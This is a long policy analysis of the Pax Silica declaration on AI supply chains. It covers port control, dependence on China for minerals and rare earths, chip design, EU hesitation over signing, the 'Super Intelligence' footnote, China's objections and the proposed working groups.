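If "hostile" describes conduct, neither port qualifies so far, because neither operator is publicly known to have blocked a ship on Beijing's orders. This reading is fairer to the companies but of little use to a government, which would have to wait for the damage before calling the control hostile.

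A workable reading between these is that control is hostile if the operator can direct the port and a hostile government can direct the operator. The Shanghai company meets this test more clearly than Landbridge, since its main shareholder is part of the Chinese state. Landbridge is private, but a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the country's intelligence work, and a company with its owner and much of its business in China would find it hard to refuse.

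Even then, the harm has to be significant. If the Bay terminal stopped work, Israel could send many ships to the port next door or to Ashdod, further south. Northern Australia has fewer alternatives, but the Australian government could probably take over the port quickly in a crisis, because the cranes and wharves would still be there. The definition does not settle whether keeping such a lease would breach the declaration.

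A terminal operator can also do harm without stopping any ships. It sees what arrives, when, and for whom, and at Haifa or Darwin the cargo could include military supplies. The harm test covers only "unauthorised exposure" of data, and a terminal operator is authorised to see its customers' shipping documents. The test would apply only once the operator passed them to somebody else, and the port's customers might never find out.

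Other members of Pax Silica have similar ports. *Strategic Shores* (Bryja, 2026), written for CSIS, another Washington think tank, presents case studies of port infrastructure in Panama, Peru, Sri Lanka and Greece. Panama and Greece have both signed the founding declaration. COSCO, a Chinese state company, owns two thirds of the company that runs the port of Piraeus, near Athens. If Greece also signs the San Francisco text, its partners will have a case where a port operator is both majority-owned and controlled by a Chinese state company.

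## Excessive dependence on single suppliers of minerals and chips

The supplier of a metal or a machine has power over its customers only if they can't easily switch to another supplier. The ten governments call this kind of reliance "excessive dependencies". They want diversified and trusted supply chains partly to keep their access to critical technologies and resources, according to ANI's report in Times of Oman.

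### Dependence and coercion

A country depends on a supplier if it could not replace that supplier quickly at a price it could afford. A large market share alone doesn't prove dependence. A country could replace its only pencil supplier within weeks, but it would need years to establish a new source of purified rare earths.

The governments do not appear to have set a figure at which dependence becomes "excessive". Under the EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, by contrast, no single outside country should supply more than 65% of the EU's yearly consumption of a strategic raw material, at any stage of processing, by 2030. A similar target would at least let the ten governments tell whether they were making progress.

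A diversified supply comes from several sources, while a trusted supply comes from sources the buyer considers safe. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* comes closest to defining trust with the phrase "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices". A government that buys all its AI chips from one American company may have a trusted supply, but it doesn't have a diversified one.

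Economic coercion is a government's use of another country's dependence to put pressure on it. The EU's 2023 anti-coercion law covers actual or threatened restrictions on trade or investment that are meant to influence a policy of the EU or a member state. Outsiders often have to infer the purpose from the timing. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands, and Japanese traders soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. Japan released the captain that month. China denied that there had been an embargo.

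Dependence can do damage without any coercion. Wafer-makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there for about two weeks in September 2024. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the conflict in the Middle East disrupted the market for helium, among other materials, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Chip factories use helium to cool wafers. Qatar, one of the main producers, signed the declaration, but its exports still depend on the strait being open.

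Even a deliberate export restriction may not be coercive. The Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted cobalt exports mainly to earn more from its cobalt, and prices rose by around 130%. China curbed sulphuric acid exports in May 2026, probably to protect its own industry after the conflict cut sulphur supplies. Such restrictions hurt buyers whatever the motive, so it makes sense that the ten governments mention disruption as well as coercion.

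Non-market practices are one cause of dependence. A state subsidises an industry until it has overcapacity, meaning its factories can make far more than customers will buy at a price that covers costs. The factories may then dump the surplus, selling it abroad for less than at home or for less than it cost to make. Foreign competitors close, and their customers then have to buy from the subsidised industry.

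The world may be coming to depend on China for copper smelting. According to the IEA, China's share of global smelting capacity grew from around 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025. Smelters charge mining companies a fee for processing their ore, and in 2026 the benchmark fee fell to zero. By 2025, smelters outside China were using less than 70% of their capacity, compared with about 85% in China. Chinese expansion and a shortage of ore both contributed to this. Many minor minerals used in electronics are by-products of copper, zinc and lead processing, so a smelter that closes stops producing those too.

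### Why refining matters more than mining

Critical minerals are those that an economy needs and whose supply could easily be interrupted. Deposits are of limited use without the capacity to process them. A rare-earth plant crushes and mills the ore, concentrates the useful part, and then separates the metals in it, a step the IEA calls the technical core of processing. Rare earths are so chemically similar that separating them can take hundreds of rounds of treatment with solvents. Other factories turn the resulting oxides into metals, alloys and finally magnets.

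China's share of rare earth production rises at each stage from mining to magnet making. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to the IEA. It also makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, up from around half two decades ago, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

The United States, for example, has a large rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California, but still depended on China for separated rare earths. For years the mine's owner, MP Materials, sent most of its concentrate to China for separation.

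Gallium is a more extreme case because it is mostly a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and companies in many countries refine bauxite without extracting the gallium. The US Geological Survey estimated that China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2024. Data centres need gallium for the lasers that send data through fibre-optic cables and, increasingly, for chips that manage power. The IEA ranks it among the materials most exposed to supply problems.

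China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks, with an average share of around 70% (Electric Energy Online, 2026, citing the IEA's 2025 outlook). Refining has mostly become more concentrated. For six important minerals, including copper, lithium and rare earths, the average share of the top three refining countries rose from around 82% in 2020 to 86% in 2024, according to the IEA.

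Rare earths were an exception in 2025, when new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia slightly reduced China's share of refining, though the new capacity is still relatively small (Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, *China retains dominance of critical raw material production*, 2026). Outside China, mining is still ahead of refining and magnet production. The IEA calculates that by 2035, existing and planned refineries outside China could process about two thirds of the expected mine output there, while planned magnet factories could use only a third.

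### China's export licences

China has required export licences for seven of the heavier rare earths since 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. These include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. The rules also cover alloys and magnets that contain the metals. An exporter has to tell the commerce ministry who will use the goods and for what, and the ministry has up to 45 working days to decide.

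China's licensing requirement applied to exports to every country, including those with which it had no dispute, but it did not ban exports. Even so, a factory that keeps only a few weeks' stock of magnets can run out while an application is pending. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. Chinese officials also learn from the applications which foreign companies need which metals, and for which products.

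Buyers outside China still pay higher prices because of the restrictions. According to IEA figures from mid-2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Even a European magnet-maker with a licensed supplier therefore has a large cost disadvantage against a Chinese one.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. It added five more rare earths and claimed authority over products made abroad if they contained Chinese rare earths or if their makers had used Chinese technology. For many goods, Chinese material worth 0.1% of the product's value would be enough for the rules to apply. Chinese officials would decide case by case on materials for making advanced chips. The United States had used a similar method for years to control foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

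After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, five days before the signing in San Francisco. It is not clear whether Beijing has extended the suspension. The suspension never covered the April rules, so exporters still need licences for the original seven metals. The IEA estimates that full application of the October rules could put at risk production worth 6.5 trillion dollars a year outside China.

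China cited national security to justify its controls, but the timing suggests that it also wanted the United States to back down on tariffs and technology restrictions. That would meet the EU's definition of coercion if the target were an EU member. The United States did something similar in May 2025, when it told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments.

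### Who holds chip design

A modern AI chip has tens or hundreds of billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand. Engineers use a kind of programming language to describe what the chip should do. Electronic design automation software then turns the description into a layout and checks that the circuit will work and that the factory can make it. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market along with Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does much of its work in the United States.

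Chip engineers can license a finished processor design and build the rest of the chip around it. The best-known licensor is Arm, which is based in Cambridge, England, and mostly owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. Firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all American, design the chips themselves. Israel has large design centres and hosts Nvidia's main networking team, and many engineers in India design chips for foreign companies.

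The ten signatories are therefore very strong in design, and their main question is how to keep that advantage. ANI's account describes no specific measures, but three kinds of coordination seem plausible.

Governments could align their licensing decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that in 2022 Arm decided not to offer one of its most powerful designs to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected both Britain and the United States to refuse a licence. If only one government had objected, Arm would have had to work out whose law applied to which part of the design.

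They could also agree on how to protect know-how. A thief can copy design files unnoticed, and an engineer in Bangalore may be working on a server in California for a company with customers in Seoul. Customs checks would therefore be less useful than common rules on who may open the files and a promise to help each other investigate thefts.

Research security means protecting university and laboratory research from theft or unwanted transfer. In July 2022 the British government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing, the first deal it had blocked under its new investment-screening law. If a laboratory in another signatory country had the same technology, the company could have asked there, unless the two governments shared what they knew. Sharing could also do harm, because chip research depends on foreign students and joint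 projects, and overly cautious officials could drive both away.

### Tracing an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a small group of chips, built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, joins two large Blackwell Ultra processors to a more ordinary processor called Grace. Both the GB300 and Rubin, the successor Nvidia has since introduced, rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

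| Stage | Main companies | Signatories with a leading role |
|---|---|---|
| Refining gallium and rare earths | Chinese refiners | None, though Australia mines rare earths |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States, Israel |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States |
| Licensed processor design (for Grace) | Arm | United Kingdom, with a Japanese owner |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Japan |
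| Lithography machines | ASML | None (Netherlands) |
| Other chip-making machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Making the processors | TSMC | None (mostly Taiwan) |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging processors with memory | TSMC | None (Taiwan) |
| Assembling servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | None (mainly Taiwanese companies, some with American plants) |
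| Running the data centre | Cloud companies | United States, with large projects in the United Arab Emirates and India |

Singapore and Qatar are missing from the right-hand column, but Singapore contributes its port and memory-chip factories, and Qatar contributes helium, gas and money to invest.

Dependence on Taiwan is decreasing. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's factory in Arizona, though it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel in the United States and Samsung in South Korea can also make very advanced chips. But Nvidia could not switch to them quickly, because a design for one company's factory needs months of rework, and often more, before another company can use it. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the ten countries would still have some advanced production, but far less than they need.

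ASML is harder to replace. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all depend on its extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the lithography machines made by Japan's Nikon and Canon can't do the same job at scale. ASML also depends on the United States, because it makes the light source for these machines in San Diego. This gives Washington a good deal of influence over where ASML sells the machines.

The United States has other arrangements with the missing countries. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, it had already aligned export policy with the Netherlands and Japan and made industrial agreements with Taiwan and South Korea before Pax Silica. The Netherlands, which was waiting for the EU to settle its position in November, may sign later. Taiwan's absence is a bigger problem for a document meant to protect the AI supply chain, because the GB300 goes through Taiwan at least twice.

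### Does diversification bring security?

The case for diversifying is easiest to make for minerals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mines to Markets* says American overdependence on China has reached "a dangerous inflection point" and predicts that diversification will remain a top priority for the next decade. Few people would call the dependence harmless after the factory closures of 2025, but it is less clear that new suppliers would solve the problem.

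A refinery outside the leading producing countries costs 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Some of the difference comes from China's scale and experience, and would remain even if China ended all its subsidies.

The IEA replies that the extra cost is like a small insurance premium. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the price of a car. Diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion over ten years, or $6 billion a year. If there were a 1% chance each year of losing a tenth of the $6.5 trillion of production that the October rules put at risk, the expected loss would be $6.5 billion a year. The investment would roughly pay for itself even on that fairly mild assumption.

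That calculation is persuasive for the world outside China as a whole, but individual companies face different incentives. Rare earths make up around 40% of the cost of a magnet, so a magnet-maker that pays extra for a safe supply may lose customers to one that does not. Governments will probably have to pay some of the premium or require everyone to buy from more than one country. The State Department wants to put 250 million dollars into a Pax Silica Fund, according to Bureaucracy Times, but that would cover little of the premium.

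New suppliers also take years to develop, and China could change its licensing rules several times in the meantime. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* describes chip factories and mineral processing as five-to-ten-year investments, at a conservative estimate, and argues that companies will hesitate while American tariffs on partner countries remain unpredictable. In Australia, the mining company Iluka received a government loan in April 2022 for a rare-earth refinery and plans to start production in 2027.

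Stockpiles can cover part of the wait. The IEA estimates that stockpiling the 11 materials it considers most at risk in countries other than the dominant supplier would have a net cost of less than 900 million dollars a year. A stockpile eventually runs out, but six months of magnets can let a carmaker survive a slow licence application and give its government time to negotiate.

Japan has tried these measures for longer than any other signatory. After the 2010 dispute, it stockpiled rare earths, helped its companies use less of them, and financed the Australian producer Lynas. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90% to around 60% over the following decade. But Suzuki had to stop a production line in 2025, partly because Japan had made much less progress with the heavier rare earths that China restricted. Investment in other suppliers seems to reduce dependence, but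 only for the specific materials it covers.

The incumbent can also cut its prices. When rare-earth prices soared after 2010, the American company Molycorp spent heavily on reopening the Mountain Pass mine. Prices then collapsed as Chinese supply returned and buyers found substitutes, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. China may not have intended this, since a large producer with spare capacity can ruin a new competitor just by selling all it can produce.

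A guaranteed minimum price deals with the problem directly. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense promised MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years. That was nearly twice the market price at the time. If the market price is lower, taxpayers pay the difference. The IEA calculates that price support would raise the annual return of a typical rare-earth refinery outside China by about 2.4 percentage points and cost the government $18 million a year. An upfront grant would add 1.3 points for $3.5 million. The grant adds much more return per dollar, but it would not save a refinery whose product sells for less than it costs to make.

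Price guarantees do not provide machinery or skills either. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for an important technique that improves magnets, and it reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price. China now also restricts exports of processing technology, so a new refinery may still depend on Chinese know-how.

The United States would probably need "total domination of every phase of production" to eliminate its vulnerabilities, as an analysis by the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs argues, but no country needs to eliminate them. A second supplier that could meet a fifth of demand would keep the most important factories open, which would make a threat to cut off exports much weaker.

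Washington's partners may replace dependence on China with dependence on the United States. American companies lead in chip design, design software and cloud computing, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that Europe already relies heavily on them for advanced chips, cloud services and large AI models. A customer can switch from Nvidia to AMD, but both companies need licences from the US Commerce Department for many exports. In November 2025 the department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security conditions. The United Arab Emirates has the money and electricity for a huge data centre, but it needs American permission to buy the chips.

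Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the United States also depends on its partners. Nvidia cannot make a GB300 without Korean memory, Japanese wafers and a British processor design, so an American government that mistreated its partners would put its own industry at risk. American companies can also challenge their government in court and lobby against restrictions that cost them sales, both of which are much harder for Chinese exporters.

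This protects some signatories better than others. South Korea could hurt Nvidia within weeks, while Qatar or the Emirates could mostly threaten to invest elsewhere. It also protected no one in June 2026, when Washington cut all foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models. The founding governments said only that they would "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and ANI reported that the signatories in San Francisco stressed the importance of "mutually beneficial access". A partner worried about American restrictions would benefit more from a promise of advance notice or a right to keep using chips and software it had already paid for.

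## Who counts as an aligned partner, and the European and Chinese objections

The ten governments call themselves "aligned partners" in a "shared endeavour". In a passage ANI quotes in Times of Oman, they affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". They say they are acting "in defence of the prosperity and independence of our peoples".

The San Francisco passage promises much less than a military alliance does, though it sounds a little like one. NATO's members have agreed to assist any member that comes under armed attack, while this passage says only that one government's vigilance makes the others safer. That is plausible for a supply chain, since a customs officer in Dubai who stops a crate of smuggled chips is helping to enforce an American export control.

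### What the ten have in common

ANI's account gives no test for who is aligned, and neither a defence treaty with America nor democracy fits the list of signatories. Only four of America's nine partners (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) have a mutual-defence treaty with it, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are ruled by hereditary monarchs.

Nor have the signatories kept their distance from China:

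- India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, two groups that also include China and Russia.
- The United Arab Emirates joined BRICS in 2024, and its telephone companies use equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei.
- Singapore has traded more goods with China than with any other country since 2013.
- Qatar has agreed to supply Chinese companies with natural gas for 27 years.

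Kazakhstan did not sign in San Francisco, but The National lists it among the members of the wider Pax Silica initiative. It would be an even harder case because it borders China and Russia and is in a customs union with Russia.

"Aligned" must therefore describe something narrower than a country's whole foreign policy. *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica* (Freitas de Sousa, 2026) quotes, in Portuguese, a draft that gives a hint. According to the draft, lasting economic security among trusted partners requires vigilant protection of the foundations of their economies, not only declarations of friendship. By that standard, what a government does about technology matters more than whom it trades with.

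The Emirati AI company G42 had to meet a standard like this. In 2023 it said it would phase out Chinese hardware because its American partners were worried about the equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The Emirates did not have to leave BRICS or remove Huawei from its telephone networks.

Singapore accepts less of the American view. In February 2025 a minister told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it would not tolerate companies using their links with Singapore to evade them. That same month, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

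A government can reasonably be called aligned if it tries to stop hostile buyers from obtaining its partners' technology through its territory. All ten could accept that definition without giving up their trade with China, but it doesn't explain why some countries are missing. Canada is a NATO member and produces germanium, a metal used in fibre-optic cables, yet it was only a guest at the launch and did not sign in San Francisco. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics call the initiative's membership inconsistent because it excludes Canada and Mexico, though he still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. The State Department convened the retreat and presumably chose the guests, so being aligned seems to depend partly on an American invitation.

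Some partners want a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that trusted partners should be included in the process of controlling technology. Governments would then apply similar standards, he said, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Several European governments want something similar but, unlike the Emirates, did not sign in November.

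### How the EU missed the signing

In the spring of 2026, officials in Brussels spent weeks debating whether to join Pax Silica. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (1 June 2026) describes it as an initiative to slow China's technological rise by coordinating export controls and joint investment in advanced chips.

Later that month Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. European politicians had long worried about an American "kill switch", the US government's ability to turn off a digital service that Europe relied on. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Western leaders arrived at the G7 summit unsettled, and the cut-off strengthened the case for European "tech sovereignty", the policy of relying less on foreign technology. About a week later, on 25 June, the Commission signed the founding declaration anyway.

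The EU did not offer to change European law in return. In early July, an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a dialogue on advanced AI models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation."

In the autumn the State Department asked the members to endorse a broader text on economic security. Euronews reported on 12 November that EU countries objected to the text's vague definitions and saw risks to their freedom to regulate. The day before, according to 凤凰网, which cites Euronews, the member states had authorised the Commission to negotiate with the United States on the EU's behalf. But they had not finished coordinating their positions, and the Commission did not get permission to sign before the ceremony on 15 November.

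Under EU law, the Commission needs separate permission to negotiate a text and to sign it, even if the text is non-binding. In 2013 it signed a non-binding agreement with Switzerland on a Swiss payment linked to Croatia's entry into the EU. The member states had authorised the talks but had not approved the result. They took the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2016 annulled the decision to sign. The Commission would have risked the same outcome if it had signed in San Francisco without their approval.

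The individual countries also had reason to wait. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands can take their own positions on national security, but the EU sets trade policy and has common rules on exports of dual-use goods, both of which the declaration covers. A country that signed early might have ended up supporting a text that the EU then tried to change.

The *Financial Times* reported on 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign that week. They had probably not signed by early December, since no announcement had appeared and Bureaucracy Times still wrote of ten nations on 3 December. This evidence is weak, because the Bureaucracy Times article is mainly about the original signing and its funding, and a late signature in a European capital might not attract much attention.

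### "Super Intelligence" and the footnote

The Trump administration wanted the declaration to use the term "Super Intelligence". The European Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood the term to mean "artificial intelligence", according to a Euronews report carried by 凤凰网.

The two terms normally mean different things. Researchers usually call an AI system superintelligent if it far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system much more broadly, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A program that sorts job applications can meet that definition. The Act has stricter rules for the most powerful general-purpose models but no category called superintelligence.

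The Commission therefore had reason to worry about either meaning of Super Intelligence. If it was a new name for AI, the EU would be using one term in its law and another in its diplomacy. If it was something beyond AI, a developer might argue that the Act did not cover its most advanced system.

The second argument would probably fail in court, because the Act's definition has no upper limit on intelligence and a political declaration cannot amend an EU regulation. The political risk was more serious, because Washington has criticised European AI rules for years and one of the proposed working groups is supposed to discuss "pro-innovation policy frameworks". European officials would not want to start that discussion using terms that made their own law look out of date.

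According to 凤凰网, a footnote in the final text states that "Super Intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some participants. This lets the EU and the Americans each keep their own meaning, but it leaves the signatories without an agreed definition of the declaration's central term.

The difference may be small in practice. Another proposed working group will deal with the adoption of SI across key economic sectors, and governments can hardly plan for that if SI may not exist yet. The Americans seem to be using "SI" as a grander name for AI, including the AI that companies already use.

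The footnote is odd in a document the EU had not signed. The State Department may have added it to make a later European signature easier. Some of the ten may also have wanted it, because South Korea and Japan have passed AI laws too and could face the same confusion of terms.

### France and the Commission

France was the most outspoken critic of Pax Silica within the EU before the Commission signed in June. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". French officials argued that joining would contradict the EU's policy of reducing its dependence on outside suppliers, including American ones. France is not on The National's list of members, which includes Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden, and it takes part only through the EU's signature.

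The Dutch government had a similar worry about ASML. According to Freitas de Sousa, it signed the founding declaration despite strong internal reservations about subordinating its industrial policy to American geopolitical priorities. The Netherlands has more to lose than France, since the United States has pressed it for years to restrict ASML's sales to China.

The European Commission said the founding declaration would strengthen the supply of chips, improve coordination among trusted allies and create opportunities for European businesses. According to 凤凰网, it also said that taking part would advance Europe's technological autonomy. France also appealed to autonomy but came to the opposite conclusion.

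The European Commission and the French disagree about how membership affects Europe's bargaining position. The Commission thinks membership gives Europe some influence over American decisions that will affect it anyway. The French fear that the United States will gain more influence over Europe than Europe gains over it.

Staying out would do little by itself to make Europe independent. According to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), the EU plans up to seven AI "gigafactories" and expects to choose their builders in early 2027. These are very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. For now, most of those chips would have to come from American designers, so even the sovereignty programme needs good relations with Washington.

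But the events of June support the French fear, and the Commission signed without any public guarantee that Washington would not cut Europeans off again. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power, and that the United States treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. Five member states signed the founding declaration alongside the EU while France attacked it, which probably weakened Europe's position further.

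The delay in November may have been the better tactic. The Commission got its footnote while the Americans still wanted its signature. After signing, it would have much less chance of getting clearer definitions or a promise of notice before the next cut-off.

### China's objection and the American answer

A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded on 16 November that China regards AI as the common wealth of humanity, 凤凰网 reports. The spokesperson said governments should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive "small circles", and that all sides should work together to develop and govern AI for everyone's benefit.

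Chinese state media developed the argument the following week. On 24 November, Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) dismissed the declaration as political. The newspaper's commentary the next day, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the ten governments of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that AI depends on collaboration at every level, because programmers build on one another's open-source work, different countries make different parts of the hardware, and developers need varied markets for their products. Excluding China, it argued, would therefore raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' own companies of customers.

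The economic part of this is fairly strong. Nvidia took a charge of 4.5 billion dollars in one quarter of 2025 after the United States required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Alternatives to Chinese refineries are also expensive.

"Blockading" is an exaggeration, though. The declaration itself bans no sales, and American policy is less consistent than the word suggests. In December 2025, four days before the first Pax Silica summit, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. China has also divided the market. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, and China's export licences have interrupted the supply of rare earths to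 factories abroad.

Some Chinese criticism targets the partners rather than Washington. Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Tao that Europe might have to accept American restrictions on chips and AI equipment and buy more American products. He thinks the United States does not treat its allies as full equals. French officials would agree with much of that, but they want Europe to depend less on everyone, while Ding warns against excluding China.

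The United States answers that the partners are defending themselves. When India signed the founding declaration in February, Helberg described it as a refusal of "weaponised dependency" and a response to coercion and blackmail, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). In November the State Department added that no country could secure the foundations of the new technology alone.

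This explains why the partners might want other suppliers, but it only partly answers the charge of exclusion. A country can open a second source of gallium without keeping China out of anything. Stopping Chinese companies from buying chip-making machines is a separate policy, justified by the concern that China might use the technology for military purposes. The declaration covers both policies under one idea of security, so a critic of the sales restrictions can easily seem to be defending economic blackmail.

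### Defensive partnership or exclusive bloc?

American diplomacy outside the declaration makes the Chinese charge harder to dismiss. In August 2026 the State Department sent governments a letter telling them to choose between the US coalition and China's framework for AI. China's main project of this kind is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 with a headquarters in Shanghai. The European Commission told EconoTimes that, as of 23 October, the EU had not been formally invited to join WAICO, so the choice was still hypothetical for the EU.

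Protecting a supply chain does not obviously require such a choice. A government could keep restricted chips away from smugglers and still send a delegate to Shanghai to discuss AI standards. The State Department might reply that WAICO would give China influence over the rules its members follow when buying and using AI, and that a country can't easily run its data centres under two sets of rules. That worry is reasonable for some technical standards, but it is a poor reason to object to membership of any organisation that includes China. India and the Emirates already belong to several.

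The United States still talks to China too. On 19 November, four days after the signing in San Francisco, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents held a summit. This does not contradict the declaration, since governments often negotiate with countries they are guarding against. But it gives a country like Singapore a good reply to the August letter. It can argue that, like Washington, it can talk to Beijing without betraying its partners.

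So far the declaration looks like a defensive partnership on paper, with an American sponsor that sometimes treats it as a bloc. The text names no adversary, and the list of signatories shows that close ties with China do not disqualify a government. The August letter points the other way, but it came from one of the ten, and nothing suggests that the other nine agreed to it. What the governments do next will be better evidence than the wording:

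| Question | A defensive partnership would | An exclusive bloc would |
|---|---|---|
| May a member also join WAICO? | Allow it, if the member still protects its partners' technology | Make the member leave one or the other |
| Who loses access to technology? | Buyers linked to a specific risk, such as military use or smuggling | Any buyer from a rival country, even for harmless goods |
| What happens if China cuts off one member? | Share supplies or give financial help | Use the dispute to demand new restrictions from all members |
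| What happens if China drops its export controls? | Relax measures that answered those controls | Keep them all |
| Do the rules apply to the United States? | Let partners challenge an American cut-off | Let Washington exempt itself |

The US and the EU helped Lithuania after China blocked much of its trade with the country in 2021, when Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there under its own name. The US government offered up to 600 million dollars in export credit, and the EU brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Neither measure required Lithuania's partners to stop trading with China. If the ten governments did something similar for a member that lost its supply of gallium or magnets, the phrase "shared endeavour" would mean more than it does now.

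Restrictions are harder to classify, because a government acting defensively may sometimes have to exclude some buyers. A ban on selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to a Chinese military supplier is both defensive and exclusionary. A ban on selling ordinary power chips to a Chinese washing-machine maker would be only exclusionary, since it would protect nobody from coercion and would give the buyer a reason to find another supplier.

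## The five working groups and the money behind them

The five working groups are meant to turn the declaration into practical cooperation by coordinating policies, strengthening technology partnerships and protecting supply chains. ANI's account in Times of Oman gives each group a subject but no task of its own, so what each would produce is partly guesswork.

In a January 2026 talk at the Hudson Institute, Helberg divided the work of Pax Silica into membership, policy and projects, and said the coalition would create "functional working groups" as it grew. The ten governments proposed these groups in the declaration ten months later.

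### What each group could do

The group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" would discuss how governments regulate AI. It could start from the June summit's statement on AI opportunity. A more concrete output would be an agreement to accept one another's safety tests, so that a developer who had tested a model in Singapore would not have to repeat the tests in Seoul. Six of the ten (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) helped launch a network of government AI institutes in November 2024, also in San Francisco. The network's members have already tested models together.

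A second group would encourage "key economic sectors", which ANI does not name, to adopt SI. If health care is one of them, the group could write a common guide for hospitals on testing diagnostic systems before buying them.

It could also build on the Foundry School, a training programme that Helberg announced in June, according to ANI's *US Unveils PaxPass for AI Goods at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The school will begin with seminars on advanced manufacturing at Stanford University, and Stanford and the State Department will write a curriculum for institutions in partner countries. Bean wants the school to grow enough to meet demand for technical education in poorer countries.

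The other obvious foundation is the programme President Trump ordered in July 2025 to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. Partners may like that less, because an Indian or Korean official could reasonably suspect that the group on adoption exists partly to sell American products. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), a funding notice from August, describes Pax Silica as "generating multi-billion dollar deals for U.S. companies".

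The third group would work on supply chains across the "SI technology stack", meaning every layer from minerals to finished models. It could set up an early-warning system. Each government would name an official to call when a factory is running out of gallium, and the ten would agree beforehand who has stock to lend. The Atlantic Council lists two American efforts from 2022 with similar aims, the Minerals Security Partnership and the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. Six of the ten signatories are among the framework's 14 members, and the framework's supply-chain agreement, in force since February 2024, created a crisis network of this kind. The new group would do better to extend that network to Britain, Israel and the Gulf states than to build another.

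The fourth group's subject, "Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs", is the hardest of the five names to interpret. A safe harbour is usually a legal rule that protects people who have followed certain steps. In trade, it could mean faster clearance for companies that have proved they know their customers. American customs officers have run a programme like this since 2001, with fewer inspections for companies that tighten their security, and the United States and several other signatories recognise one another's trusted companies. But "safe harbours" could also mean secure ports. Bureaucracy Times describes the group's subject as secure industrial hubs. A cargo-checking system in Panama and an industrial hub in the Philippines, both American projects, each fit at least one reading of the name.

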